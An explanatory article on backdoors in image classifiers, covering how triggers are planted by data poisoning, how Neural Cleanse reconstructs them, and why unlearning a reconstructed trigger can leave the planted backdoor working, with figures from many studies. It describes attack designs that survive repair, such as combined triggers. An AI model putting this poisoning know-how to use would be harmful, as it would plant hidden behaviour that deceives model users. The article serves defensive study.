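# Why unlearning a reconstructed trigger can leave a backdoor working

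## How is a backdoor unlearned from a reconstructed trigger?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained a machine-learning model to show only when an input contains a trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its user expects. The trigger can be as simple as a white square in the corner of a photograph. Anyone who downloads a trained model, or pays another company to train one, may receive a backdoor with it and has no list of triggers to check for.

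One common repair is to search for an input change that makes the model assign images to one class, then retrain the model to ignore that change. The search is called trigger reconstruction (or trigger inversion), and the retraining is called unlearning. The search often finds a change that differs from the attacker's trigger. Unlearning it sometimes removes the backdoor anyway, but sometimes the attacker's trigger still works in a model that its owner now believes is clean.

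### Planting the trigger

The attack dates from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which planted backdoors by data poisoning, which means tampering with the examples a model learns from. To backdoor a classifier of handwritten digits, an attacker picks a target class, such as the digit 4, and a trigger, such as a white square in the bottom right corner. They stamp the square on a random portion of the training images and change the labels of those images to 4. The model is then trained as usual. Because the square always appears with the label 4 in the altered images, the model learns a shortcut from the square to 4 as well as the shapes of the digits. It still classifies an ordinary 7 correctly, but it labels a 7 with the white square as a 4.

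The square here is the planted trigger: the pattern or transformation that the attacker used in training. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the training step as the minimisation of one sum over two sets of examples:

Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean images + Σ L(f(x̃), t) over the stamped ones

Here f is the model, L the usual loss, x̃ a stamped image and t the target class. Both halves use the same loss, so an attacker who can add images to a dataset doesn't need to change the training code.

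Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues exclude inputs from the target class because, if the target is 4, classifying a triggered 4 as a 4 doesn't show whether the backdoor works. Some papers count every triggered input, and under that definition a perfectly repaired ten-class model would still have an ASR of about 10%.

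A good attack barely changes accuracy on clean inputs, and the user's test set contains no white squares, so ordinary testing misses the backdoor. In the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, the backdoored networks had an error rate on clean images at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network. The same researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and their backdoored classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

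Attack success rate (ASR) is measured for a particular trigger. After a repair there are at least two to measure, one for the planted trigger and one for the reconstructed trigger, and they can differ widely. Researchers who planted the trigger themselves can measure both, but a real defender has only the reconstructed trigger. Clean accuracy should be measured too, because a repair that wrecks the model also lowers the ASR. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that roughly 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported an ASR, while only about 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy.

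### Searching for it

The best-known version of the repair is from 2019. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, started from the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut, so pushing images into the target class should take less change than pushing them into any other class. They write it as a chain of inequalities:

δ(all→t) ≤ |T| ≪ min δ(all→i), for every class i other than t

The left-hand term is the size of the smallest change that sends images of every class to the target class t. It cannot exceed the size of the planted trigger, |T|, because the planted trigger is itself such a change. The second inequality holds if the attacker chose a small trigger, as someone trying to stay unnoticed plausibly would.

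The defender needs the trained model, some computing power and a set of correctly labelled clean images. They do not need the poisoned data. To search, they first fix what a trigger may look like. Neural Cleanse uses a mask m and a pattern Δ:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, and the pattern Δ holds a colour for each. Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the image; where m is 0, the image is unchanged; and values in between blend the two. For example, a white 4 × 4 square trigger has a white pattern and a mask with ones at the square's sixteen pixels and zeros everywhere else. The same m and Δ apply to every image.

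The search then looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over the clean images. The term ℓ is the classification loss, which is small when the model puts x′ in the suspected class y_t. The term |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its entries, which for a hard-edged patch is simply the number of pixels covered. The weight λ sets how much size counts against success, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it as the search ran so that more than 99% of the clean images ended up in the suspected class. The size term is essential. Without it, the search could paint a complete 4 over every image and succeed on a model with no backdoor at all.

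The search changes only m and Δ and keeps the model's weights fixed. Mask values can be fractional, which lets the search use gradient descent, since a mask restricted to zeros and ones would have no gradient.

Because the defender does not know the target class, they run one search per class. That means ten searches for digits and 1,283 for one of the face recognisers that Wang and colleagues tested, at 14.6 seconds each, or 5.2 hours on a single graphics card. (Stopping the searches early and finishing only the promising ones cut this to 1.3 hours.)

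Each search returns some candidate, backdoor or no backdoor, so the defender still has to decide which candidates are suspicious. Neural Cleanse compares their sizes. It takes the median of the mask norms, measures how far each norm lies from that median, and takes the median of those distances, the median absolute deviation or MAD. The anomaly index of a class is

distance of its norm from the median ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

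If the norms follow a normal distribution, the constant puts the index on the scale of standard deviations. Suppose the median norm is 60, the MAD is 10 and the candidate for the digit 4 has a norm of 12. Its index is 48 ÷ 14.8, or about 3.2. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose index is above 2 and whose norm is below the median. Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts, and the index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one.

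### Retraining the model

Once a class stands out, the defender treats that class's candidate trigger as the reconstructed trigger. They draw a clean sample of 10% of the original training data, stamp the trigger on a fifth of that sample, and keep the correct labels. Then they fine-tune the model on the whole sample for one pass (epoch).

This reverses the poisoning step. The attacker trained the model to classify images with a square as 4, and the defender retrains it on 7s that have a square but are still labelled 7, so relying on the square now makes the model less accurate. The unstamped four-fifths of the sample are included to preserve ordinary performance. Gradient descent determines which weights to change, whereas in pruning, another repair that Wang and colleagues tried, the defender has to choose which neurons to switch off.

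In all six models this brought the ASR of the planted trigger down to 6.7% or less.

Neural Cleanse is old for the field, but its approach is still current. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists reconstructing a trigger and then unlearning it as one of three main types of repair. The other two are pruning suspect neurons and training the model against deliberately distorted inputs.

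### What the repair takes for granted

This approach works only if the planted trigger has the form that the defender is searching for. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks that reconstruction methods generally assume fixed patterns. Veldanda and Garg (2020) write in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* that Neural Cleanse assumes a small, contiguous patch and a single target class.

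These restrictions come from different parts of the method. The formula uses one mask and one pattern for all images, so it cannot exactly represent a trigger that the attacker computes separately for each image, or one that slightly bends the picture. The size penalty works against other triggers that the formula can represent. For example, a faint pattern blended over a whole picture has a mask of 0.1 everywhere. On a 32 × 32 image, that mask sums to about 102, compared with 16 for the white square, so the penalty pushes the search toward something smaller. Running one search per class also assumes that the trigger sends all images to the same class.

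The repair also assumes that unlearning the reconstructed trigger will disable the planted one, which may not appear in the fine-tuning data at all. This should work if both triggers act through the same internal features, because weight changes that disable one should then disable the other. But if they act through different features, the model can stop responding to the reconstructed trigger and still respond to the planted one.

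Unlearning can disable a reconstructed trigger before it disables the planted one. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports this for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The planted trigger's attack success rate (ASR) kept falling after the reconstructed trigger's ASR had reached zero. The remedy was to keep strengthening the unlearning past that point, typically for ten more steps. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but a defender who can measure only the reconstructed trigger can't check that ten steps were enough.

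In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) gave the defender the planted trigger itself, not a reconstruction, and fine-tuned the model on it. When the trigger was a fixed pattern, its attack success rate fell close to chance, but other input changes often still sent images to the target class. The researchers computed those changes separately for each image, though, and small tailored distortions can also fool unpoisoned models. A single pattern that worked on every image would be stronger evidence that the backdoor survived.

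### Three ways to fail

A high planted-trigger ASR after an attempted repair can come about in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

The search may flag no class. If every anomaly index stays below 2, the defender concludes that the model is clean and unlearns nothing. This happens when the target class does not need an unusually small mask. In tests by Wang and colleagues on 32 × 32 traffic signs, white squares larger than 14 × 14 pixels kept the index below the threshold. The search can also miss an all-to-all attack, which sends each class to a different one, typically the next. Its trigger turns a 3 into a 4 but a 4 into a 5, so stamping it on every image does not send them all to a single class.

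The search may also flag the wrong class or pattern. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that Neural Cleanse finds highly successful patterns for any class, including classes nobody attacked. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the pattern it found for "airplane" resembles an actual airplane. Unlearning that pattern trains the model to overlook airplanes, and there is no particular reason this would weaken a backdoor aimed at another class. A wrong flag does little harm when the right class is flagged too. Wang and colleagues had 23 false flags in one face recogniser and one in another, but the search also flagged the true target in both, and patching the extra classes lowered clean accuracy by less than 1%.

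In the remaining case, the search flags the right class and the defender unlearns the reconstructed trigger, but the planted trigger still works. Isolating this failure requires giving the defender the correct class. *NNoculation* (2020), which proposes a rival defence, includes such a test. Neural Cleanse identified the correct target class in only two of eight backdoored models. For five of the others, the researchers supplied the class and then ran the repair. All figures in the table are the ASR of the planted trigger; where there are three triggers, they are in the order lipstick, eyebrow highlighter, sunglasses.

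| Planted trigger | Target class found unaided? | ASR before | ASR after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-it note on traffic signs | Yes | 99.8% | 12.4% |
| Photo filter over traffic signs | Yes | 90.1% | 29.0% |
| Lipstick on faces | No | 91.5% | 28.4% |
| Sunglasses on faces | No | 100.0% | 38.1% |
| Red square and yellow triangle together | No | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Three face triggers, one target class | No | 92.2%, 92.2%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 8.7% |
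| Three face triggers, one target class each | No | 91.5%, 91.4%, 100% | 30.8%, 0%, 95.7% |
| Pixel pattern on digits, all-to-all | No | 95.9% | No result |

The starkest failure involves a backdoor that activates only when a red square and a yellow triangle are both present. Unlearning had essentially no effect on it, even with the class given. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 87.7% to 88.6%, so a defender relying on that number would have concluded that the repair had worked.

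These are small networks, with one model per attack. Veldanda and Garg print the same Neural Cleanse figures for the seven models with a result, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Even when given the right class, the search may have found the wrong pattern. It may have found an ordinary shortcut into that class, unrelated to the backdoor, or a different pattern that activates the backdoor, which unlearning then failed to remove. The ASR is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing what the triggers do inside the network.

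## Why does reconstruction return a different trigger?

Trigger reconstruction minimises a formula with no term for resemblance to the planted trigger, and the defender doesn't have that trigger to compare the result with. So the search can work as designed and still return a pattern the attacker never used.

Wang and colleagues knew the planted trigger in all six of their models, so they could compare it with the reconstructed one. The table gives the mask norm of each.

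| Model | Planted trigger | Reconstructed trigger | Same place on the image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 16 | 12.00 | Yes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 16 | 14.71 | Yes |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | Yes |
| PubFig (faces) | 576 | 171.11 | Yes |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 3,481 | 311.24 | No |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 3,598 | 574.24 | No |

The trigger in the first four models is a white square, planted by data poisoning as in *BadNets*. The last two models were backdoored with Trojan Attack, in which the attacker picks neurons inside a trained network, designs a trigger that activates them strongly, and retrains the network to connect them to the target class. In these two models, the reconstructed trigger looks nothing like the planted one and has a small fraction of its norm.

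The reconstructed triggers nevertheless worked at least as well as the planted ones. Every reconstructed trigger had an attack success rate above 97.5%, while the planted triggers had rates above 97.0%.

### Pixels the search can do without

The size penalty grows with every pixel in the mask, so the search keeps a pixel only if dropping it would raise the classification loss by more than it would lower the penalty. Suppose a network already assigns a face to the target class when the image contains a third of a white square. The search then drops the other two-thirds, because they add to the penalty without improving the attack.

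Wang and colleagues give this as one of two reasons for the differences they saw. It probably also explains why the 24 × 24 square on PubFig shrank to 30% of its norm while the 4 × 4 square on traffic signs kept 92%, since a large square has more pixels to spare. (The norms don't show exactly how many pixels survived. A norm of 171 could mean 171 fully replaced pixels or 342 half-blended ones.)

Norms also don't show whether the surviving pixels belong to the planted trigger. To measure this, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, planted squares and Firefox logos of various sizes in the corners of images, ran Neural Cleanse, and calculated precision and recall. Precision is the share of the reconstructed mask that lies on the planted trigger, and recall is the share of the planted trigger that the mask covers.

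When the planted trigger was a 100 × 100 black square on ImageNet photographs, the reconstructed trigger lay entirely inside the square but covered less than 4% of it (precision 1.000, recall 0.038). Recall was never above 0.135 across the 20 backdoored ImageNet models. In three of them, the reconstructed and planted triggers did not overlap at all, which pruning redundant pixels cannot explain on its own.

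TABOR, a rival to Neural Cleanse, adds further penalties to the search, for example on scattered masks and on masks that cover the main object in the picture. These raised recall from 0.043 to 0.932 for one 60 × 60 square, but recall never exceeded 0.271 for the Firefox logos on ImageNet. The added penalties are also based on a guess that attackers put triggers in corners and leave the main object visible, so a defender who guesses differently will get a different trigger from the same model.

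### What the model learned

Wang and colleagues' other reason is that the network may never have learned the planted trigger's exact shape and colour. In their models for colour images, the planted trigger was a white square, but the reconstructed triggers contained many non-white pixels. The pattern that activated the backdoor most effectively was apparently slightly different from the one in the training data.

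In the digit example, the poisoned dataset contains no correctly labelled 7s with a grey square or a square missing a corner. Nothing in training therefore stops the network from treating these similar patterns as the trigger.

Attackers have a reason to want slightly altered versions of a trigger to work as well as the exact one. Abad and colleagues point out that a trigger for real use has to survive compression and resizing. But an attacker can also make near copies less likely to work while keeping the planted trigger effective, as in BELT, an earlier attack described in *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026).

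A much wider range of patterns may activate the backdoor in the two Trojan Attack models. Wang and colleagues think this is because retraining a network around a few chosen neurons also disturbs others. The search then returns one of the smallest of these patterns, wherever it is on the image. This explanation fits the results, but it was proposed after they were known, and both models started from the same face recogniser.

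### One form of trigger per search

A search can only return a trigger that its formula can represent. Neural Cleanse blends one fixed pattern into every image. *CEPA* (2024) presents a later method that instead adds a separate set of values to each image's pixels. In a test with a BadNets patch in the lower right corner, the reconstructed trigger was in the correct place but looked different from the patch.

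Some of that difference arises because no single added pattern is equivalent to a white patch. Turning a pixel white by addition takes a large value where the image is dark and a small one where it is light. The method can also leave small values at pixels that the planted trigger doesn't change.

A search for stamps returns a stamp even if the planted trigger is of another kind, such as a slight bending of the image. That stamp may activate the backdoor in a different way than the planted trigger does, or it may have nothing to do with the backdoor and instead imitate visual features of the target class.

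Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, show this on a face recogniser, where Neural Cleanse tended to produce a face instead of the trigger. They attribute this to the network spending many more training epochs on faces than on the trigger, which gives facial features more influence on the gradients that guide the search. That explanation can't hold for all face recognisers, because Wang and colleagues' searches on YouTube Face and PubFig returned patches in the right place. It may hold for triggers that overlap with the face or blend into it, which are the main focus of *Isolate Trigger*.

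### Where the search starts

The search starts from an initial mask and pattern, often random, and improves them with gradient descent. A neural network's loss has many local minima, and the search settles into one of them.

In one of the TABOR results on traffic signs, the search stopped at a poor solution. The planted trigger was a 6 × 6 white square. The reconstructed mask covered 75% of the square, but only 19% of the mask lay on the square, so the mask was about four times as large as the planted trigger. The planted trigger would have incurred a much lower size penalty, but the search did not find it.

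The search can return different triggers from the same model when it starts from different points. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (Qiao, Yang and Li, 2019) repeated the search with different random seeds and found a range of triggers, many with a higher attack success rate than the planted one. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) lists this inconsistency between runs as a limitation of the approach.

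### What the triggers do inside the network

The repair depends less on what the two triggers look like than on whether they act through the same features. A classifier's early layers turn the image into a list of numbers, the feature vector, and its last layer computes the class from that vector only. Abad and colleagues compare this process to a hash function, which maps many different inputs to the same output.

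They describe a trigger's effect as a direction in feature space:

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

Here μ_clean is the average feature vector of a set of clean images, and μ_trig is the average for the same images with the planted trigger. Two patterns with no pixels in common use the same backdoor if they both push the features along d. Two patterns can also reach the target class by pushing the features in different directions, and comparing the patterns' pixels won't distinguish these cases.

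Wang and colleagues picked the 1% of neurons in each network's second-to-last layer whose activation rose most when the planted trigger was added. These neurons were enough to run the backdoor, since the attack still worked with all the others in that layer set to zero. The table shows their average activation on clean images and on images with each trigger. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers picked the top 1% for each trigger and divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one.

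| Model | Clean images | Reconstructed trigger | Planted trigger | Overlap of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 | 0.807 |
| GTSRB | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 | 0.892 |
| YouTube Face | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 | 0.583 |
| PubFig | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 | 0.775 |
| Trojan Square | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 | 0.104 |
| Trojan Watermark | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 | 0.117 |

Activations have no common scale across networks, so they can only be compared within each row. On GTSRB, the reconstructed trigger raised the activation 87% as much as the planted trigger did. On Trojan Square, the figure was only 40%. Some shortfall is expected, because the researchers chose these neurons for their response to the planted trigger.

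Wang and colleagues conclude from the activations that both triggers activate the same backdoor neurons in all six models. For the two Trojan models, this is hard to accept without qualification because the overlap is low. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.104 share about 19% of their members, compared with about 94% for GTSRB. In these models, the reconstructed trigger excites the planted trigger's neurons somewhat but works mostly through others. The measurements are coarse, though. In the GTSRB network, the layer has 512 neurons, so the top 1% is only about five.

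A trigger's appearance is a poor guide to which neurons it activates. On PubFig, the reconstructed trigger had less than a third of the planted trigger's norm, but the neurons the two activated still overlapped by 0.775.

The internal differences mattered when Wang and colleagues pruned the neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger. On GTSRB, the ASRs of both triggers fell together, and pruning 30% of the neurons brought them close to zero. On Trojan Square, the same amount of pruning cut the reconstructed trigger's ASR to 10.1%, the only figure a defender would have seen, but left the planted trigger's at 87.3%.

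A filter based on the reconstructed trigger also worked less well on the Trojan models than on the BadNets models. It rejected images whose neuron activations were as high as those the reconstructed trigger produces. At a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of clean images, it missed less than 1.7% of images with the planted trigger in each BadNets model, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models.

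Unlearning worked on all six models, including the two in which the original and reconstructed triggers activated mostly different neurons. So this mismatch is a warning sign that unlearning may fail, but unlearning can still work despite it.

### What a defender can learn from the search

A high attack success rate is weak evidence that the reconstructed trigger matches the planted one, because the search is designed to find triggers with a high success rate. Neural Cleanse can usually find such a trigger even for classes that nobody attacked.

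Hwang and Seok define "functional recovery" as finding any trigger whose ASR reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%. The planted trigger qualifies, but a great many others may too. A successful search shows only that the reconstructed trigger is one of those that qualify.

Some reconstructed triggers may not use the backdoor at all. *UNICORN* (2023) warns that a direct search tends to find general transformations that are not specific to the backdoor, and proposes constraining the network's internal activations as well as its output during the search. A stricter check is whether a candidate pushes the features along Abad and colleagues' direction d, because one that does is probably using the backdoor. But calculating d requires images with the planted trigger, so this check is for researchers who planted the backdoor themselves.

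The search can still help detect a backdoor, because an unusually small trigger for one class is suspicious even if it differs from the attacker's. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, found that three teams' reconstruction methods consistently separated backdoored models from clean ones well across 17 rounds of testing. It adds that these methods assume a trigger that is consistent and small in feature space.

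Repairing a model takes more information than detecting a backdoor, and the search supplies little of that extra information. The defender cannot infer the planted trigger's size from the reconstructed one, since their norms can differ as much as 311 and 3,481 do on Trojan Square. The reconstructed trigger's position is not reliable either. It is sensible to rerun the search from several random starts, because different results would mean that the class has more than one working trigger. But if the results agree, the search may still be finding the same wrong pattern each time.

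## When does unlearning a different trigger still remove the planted one?

Suppose a trigger flips an image to the target class when it raises that class's score by more than 5. The backdoor runs through two internal channels, a and b, and each adds 6 to the score when a trigger activates it. The planted trigger activates both, adding 12. Because the search penalises size, it reconstructs a smaller trigger that activates only a, which is enough to flip the image. Unlearning this reconstructed trigger cuts a's contribution to 0. The reconstructed trigger then adds nothing, but the planted trigger still adds 6 through b, so it still works.

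Now suppose each channel adds only 3. Neither reaches 5 alone, so the search has to return a pattern that activates both. Unlearning must push their combined contribution below 5. The planted trigger depends on the same sum, so it fails too, even if it looks nothing like the reconstructed one.

The two cases differ in whether the backdoor has spare capacity, and real backdoors often seem to have it. In Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign model, 1% of a layer's neurons were enough for the backdoor to work, but they had to prune close to 30% to stop it. They attribute this to redundant pathways, since lower-ranked neurons can still activate the backdoor after the top 1% are removed.

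A repair that targets only one channel can still disable the planted trigger if it overshoots. If fine-tuning pushes a's contribution down to −2, the planted trigger gains only 4 and stops working, even though b is intact. This may be why extra unlearning steps helped in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*. However, a pattern that activates b alone would still flip images.

The arithmetic extends to any number of channels. Let w list what each channel adds to the score, and let p and r list how strongly the planted and reconstructed triggers activate each one. The planted trigger's gain is then w·p. If unlearning changes w only along r, and stops when the reconstructed trigger gains nothing, the planted trigger's gain falls by

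(w·r)(r·p) / (r·r)

In the first case above, that is 6 × 1 / 1 = 6, half of the original 12. If the triggers share no channels, r·p is zero and nothing carries over. Real networks are not linear, and fine-tuning changes their weights for other reasons too, so only experiments can show how much carries over.

### Carry-over in six models

Wang and colleagues tried three repairs on each of their six models: unlearning the reconstructed trigger, unlearning the planted trigger, and fine-tuning on clean images. Every ASR in the table is for the planted trigger.

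| Model | Before repair | Reconstructed trigger unlearned | Planted trigger unlearned | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.00% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.00% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

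The first four rows are good evidence of carry-over. Fine-tuning on clean images left those backdoors with success rates over 93%, so the stamped images must have removed them. Unlearning the reconstructed trigger was also nearly as effective as unlearning the planted one.

The gap was largest on the two face models. Across the four BadNets models, remaining ASR was lower when the two triggers activated more of the same neurons, as the channel arithmetic predicts. GTSRB had the greatest overlap (0.892) and the lowest remaining ASR, followed by MNIST, PubFig and YouTube Face (0.583). But these are only four models, each on a different dataset, and PubFig was repaired with the full training set while the others were repaired with a 10% sample.

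The two Trojan models provide little evidence about whether unlearning one trigger removes another, because fine-tuning on clean images alone nearly disabled the backdoor in one and completely disabled it in the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that Trojan Attack depends on a few precisely tuned neurons, which ordinary fine-tuning disturbs, whereas BadNets poisoning changes weights in every layer. Fine-tuning also repaired damage from the attack, raising Trojan Square's accuracy on clean images from 70.8% to 79.2%, slightly above the model's 77.2% before the attack.

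Pruning is more informative about Trojan Square because it involves no retraining. It cut the reconstructed trigger's ASR to 10.1% but left the planted trigger's at 87.3%, which is the two-channel failure in a real network. Unlearning brought the planted trigger's ASR down to 3.7% on the same model, and Wang and colleagues count this contrast in its favour. But the clean-image column suggests that almost any retraining would have removed this backdoor, whatever trigger the defender had found.

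A white square is an easy pattern to reconstruct, so Wang and colleagues also planted squares of randomly coloured pixels in the four BadNets settings. Unlearning reduced the ASR to below 4.2% in all of them and lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.1%. An imperfect reconstruction was therefore enough for unlearning to work on small patches at a fixed position.

### One reconstructed trigger or many

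Small patches don't always give such steady results. Qiao and colleagues tested 51 of them on CIFAR-10, in the most systematic study of how much a repair depends on which trigger the search returns.

A 3 × 3 patch of black and white pixels has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, or 51 if rotations, reflections and colour inversions count as the same pattern. Qiao and colleagues planted each of the 51 in its own copy of a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, by stamping the pattern at a random position on 1% of the training images. The triggers' ASRs ranged from 92.3% to 99.8%.

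The ordinary repair was to search for a single 3 × 3 trigger by gradient descent on its pixels, then fine-tune the model with that trigger on 1% of the images and the correct labels. This was done ten times per model, from random starting patterns, and left the planted trigger with an ASR between 2.4% and 51.4%. Nearly every run removed the easier planted triggers, but for the harder ones the ASR varied widely from run to run.

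The defender knew the trigger's size, so the search had no mask to shrink and no size penalty. This makes the experiment less realistic but more informative, because the mismatch must have come from what the network had learned and from where the search started. Adjusting the penalty, or even guessing the exact size, therefore doesn't solve the problem.

Their alternative, MESA (max-entropy staircase approximator), learns a whole distribution of working triggers. A small network G turns random noise z into 3 × 3 patterns, and training minimises

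max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α·H

F is the probability that the backdoored model gives to the target class when an image carries the pattern. The first term disappears once that probability exceeds β, so training doesn't push the generator to concentrate on the single strongest trigger. H estimates the patterns' entropy, and α sets how strongly training rewards variety. The generator produced only a few patterns when α was 0, and when α was 10 its patterns varied so much that many no longer worked. Qiao and colleagues chose 0.1.

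During unlearning, the generator supplies a new batch of triggers at every step. Unlearning these triggers brought the planted trigger's ASR to between 1.2% and 5.9% across all 51 models, with an average of 3.4%. Unlearning the planted trigger itself gave an average of 2.4%, so not knowing it left the ASR only about one percentage point higher. Neither repair reduced clean accuracy.

Those figures are for β = 0.9, which the researchers could tell was the best setting only because they had the planted triggers to test with. But the choice mattered little, since the ASR stayed below 9.1% for all the settings they tried.

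The model with a checkerboard backdoor responded to the checkerboard, to its colour inverse, and to a range of patterns in between. A search can therefore return the inverse, in which every pixel is wrong. Unlearning the inverse trains the model on only one end of the range, so the planted trigger at the other end may still work.

The defender may not need a generator to get this benefit. Qiao and colleagues compared MESA with unlearning one reconstructed trigger, but they didn't test the simpler approach of unlearning all ten triggers from their repeated searches together. They also didn't try random 3 × 3 patches. Varied stamps might make a model less sensitive to small patches in general, in which case the search would explain less of the benefit.

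### Does a closer match repair better?

Sun and colleagues claim in *Isolate Trigger* that when the defender knows the target class, unlearning brings the attack success rate below 30% even with randomly generated images as triggers. This is in tension with their other claim, that a closer reconstruction gives a better repair and defenders should therefore put more effort into precision.

They report no experiment for the first claim. They cite a defence called BAERASER, from Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*. BAERASER doesn't use random images as its triggers. It searches with MESA and throws away candidates whose ASR is too low. It does, however, have an unusual unlearning step, which minimises

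α[L(f(x), y) − L(f(x̃), t)] + β Σ ωₖ |θₖ − θₖ⁰|

Here x is a clean image with correct label y, x̃ is a stamped image and t is the target class. Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss for t on stamped images, which moves the model away from the target class without specifying which class it should choose instead. Liu and colleagues found that raising this loss alone badly damaged performance on clean images. The last sum therefore penalises changes from the original weights θ⁰, and the penalty ωₖ is larger for weights to which the clean-image loss is more sensitive. They report that the method lowers the ASR by 98% on average across three attacks and four datasets, with accuracy drops of less than 5%.

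An objective like this could explain how random images might help. Each stamped image pushes the target class's score down, whatever the stamp, which makes the class harder to reach with any trigger. It would also explain why the defender has to know the target class. Ordinary unlearning instead trains the model on stamped images with their correct labels. The model probably already classifies a photograph with a random stamp correctly, so this training changes very little. It would be similar to the clean-image fine-tuning that left Wang and colleagues' BadNets models with attack success rates above 93%.

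The 30% figure doesn't hold as a general rule. Qiao and colleagues' ordinary repair targeted the right class with a trigger that the search had optimised for that class, but the worst run still left an ASR of 51.4%. In *NNoculation*, the backdoor that needed both a red square and a yellow triangle kept an ASR of 99.8%, even though the repair was also given the right class. Even an ASR of 30% is hardly a success for the defender, because an attacker who can try again will usually get through within a few attempts.

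For their second claim, Sun and colleagues do have data. Their search pushes each image away from its own class instead of toward a suspected target, which is meant to avoid drawing the target class's ordinary features. To decide where on the image to search, they perturb one position i at a time and calculate

Eᵢ = ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖ − ‖f_s(x) − f_s(xᵢ)‖

where f is the suspect model and f_s is a model that the defender trains on a small clean dataset. Positions that matter to both models largely cancel out. The search keeps those with middling values, on the assumption that ordinary features score highest, noise scores lowest and the trigger lies in between.

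The table lists their six results in order of the average pixel difference between the reconstructed and planted triggers.

| Dataset and planted trigger | Average pixel difference | Planted trigger's ASR after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two separate patches | 0.0026 | 0.04% |
| MNIST, one patch | 0.0052 | 0.10% |
| GTSRB, one patch | 0.0224 | 0.13% |
| PubFig, coloured square over the face | 0.0708 | 0.22% |
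| MNIST, stripes over the whole image | 0.2290 | 2.17% |
| GTSRB, stripes over the whole image | 0.2897 | 2.60% |

The two columns put the rows in exactly the same order, but each row is a different combination of dataset and attack. Stripes that cover a whole image may be harder both to reconstruct and to unlearn, so the columns could rise together even if precision had no effect on the repair. Testing the claim would require unlearning several reconstructions of different quality on the same model. Sun and colleagues could have done this, since they ran three rival searches on the same models and measured how close each came, but they report repair results only for their own search.

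The table could equally support the opposite conclusion. The worst reconstruction differed from the planted trigger about a hundred times as much as the best one did, yet unlearning it still lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 2.6%.

Comparisons that keep the model fixed give some evidence that a closer match to the planted trigger helps, at least when the ordinary search has done badly. Unlearning the planted trigger beat unlearning a reconstructed one on YouTube Face (0% against 6.7%), and in Qiao and colleagues' experiment it beat many of the single-trigger repairs by a wide margin. But these comparisons don't show that the match has to be visual. MESA came within a point of the ideal repair by covering many triggers, most of which must have looked different from the planted one.

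### A condition for complete removal

Zhu and colleagues try to derive what an unlearning task must do to remove a backdoor completely. They treat the model's history as three tasks in sequence: learning to classify clean images, learning the backdoor, and unlearning it. When a model forgets an old task while learning a new one, this is called catastrophic forgetting. It is usually a problem, but here the defender wants the model to forget the second task while remembering the first.

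Let θ_c, θ_b and θ_u be the weights after each of the three tasks. By "complete" unlearning, Zhu and colleagues mean that the final model gives the same outputs as the clean model, both on clean images and on images with the planted trigger. To analyse this, they assume that the network's output changes linearly with its weights:

f_after(x) = f_before(x) + ⟨∇f₀(x), θ_after − θ_before⟩

The gradient ∇f₀(x) records how sensitive the output for x is to each weight, and it stays constant throughout training. This is the neural tangent kernel approximation, which is accurate for extremely wide networks under certain conditions and only rough for ordinary ones. For an image x_b with the planted trigger, complete unlearning then requires

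⟨∇f₀(x_b), (θ_u − θ_b) + (θ_b − θ_c)⟩ = 0

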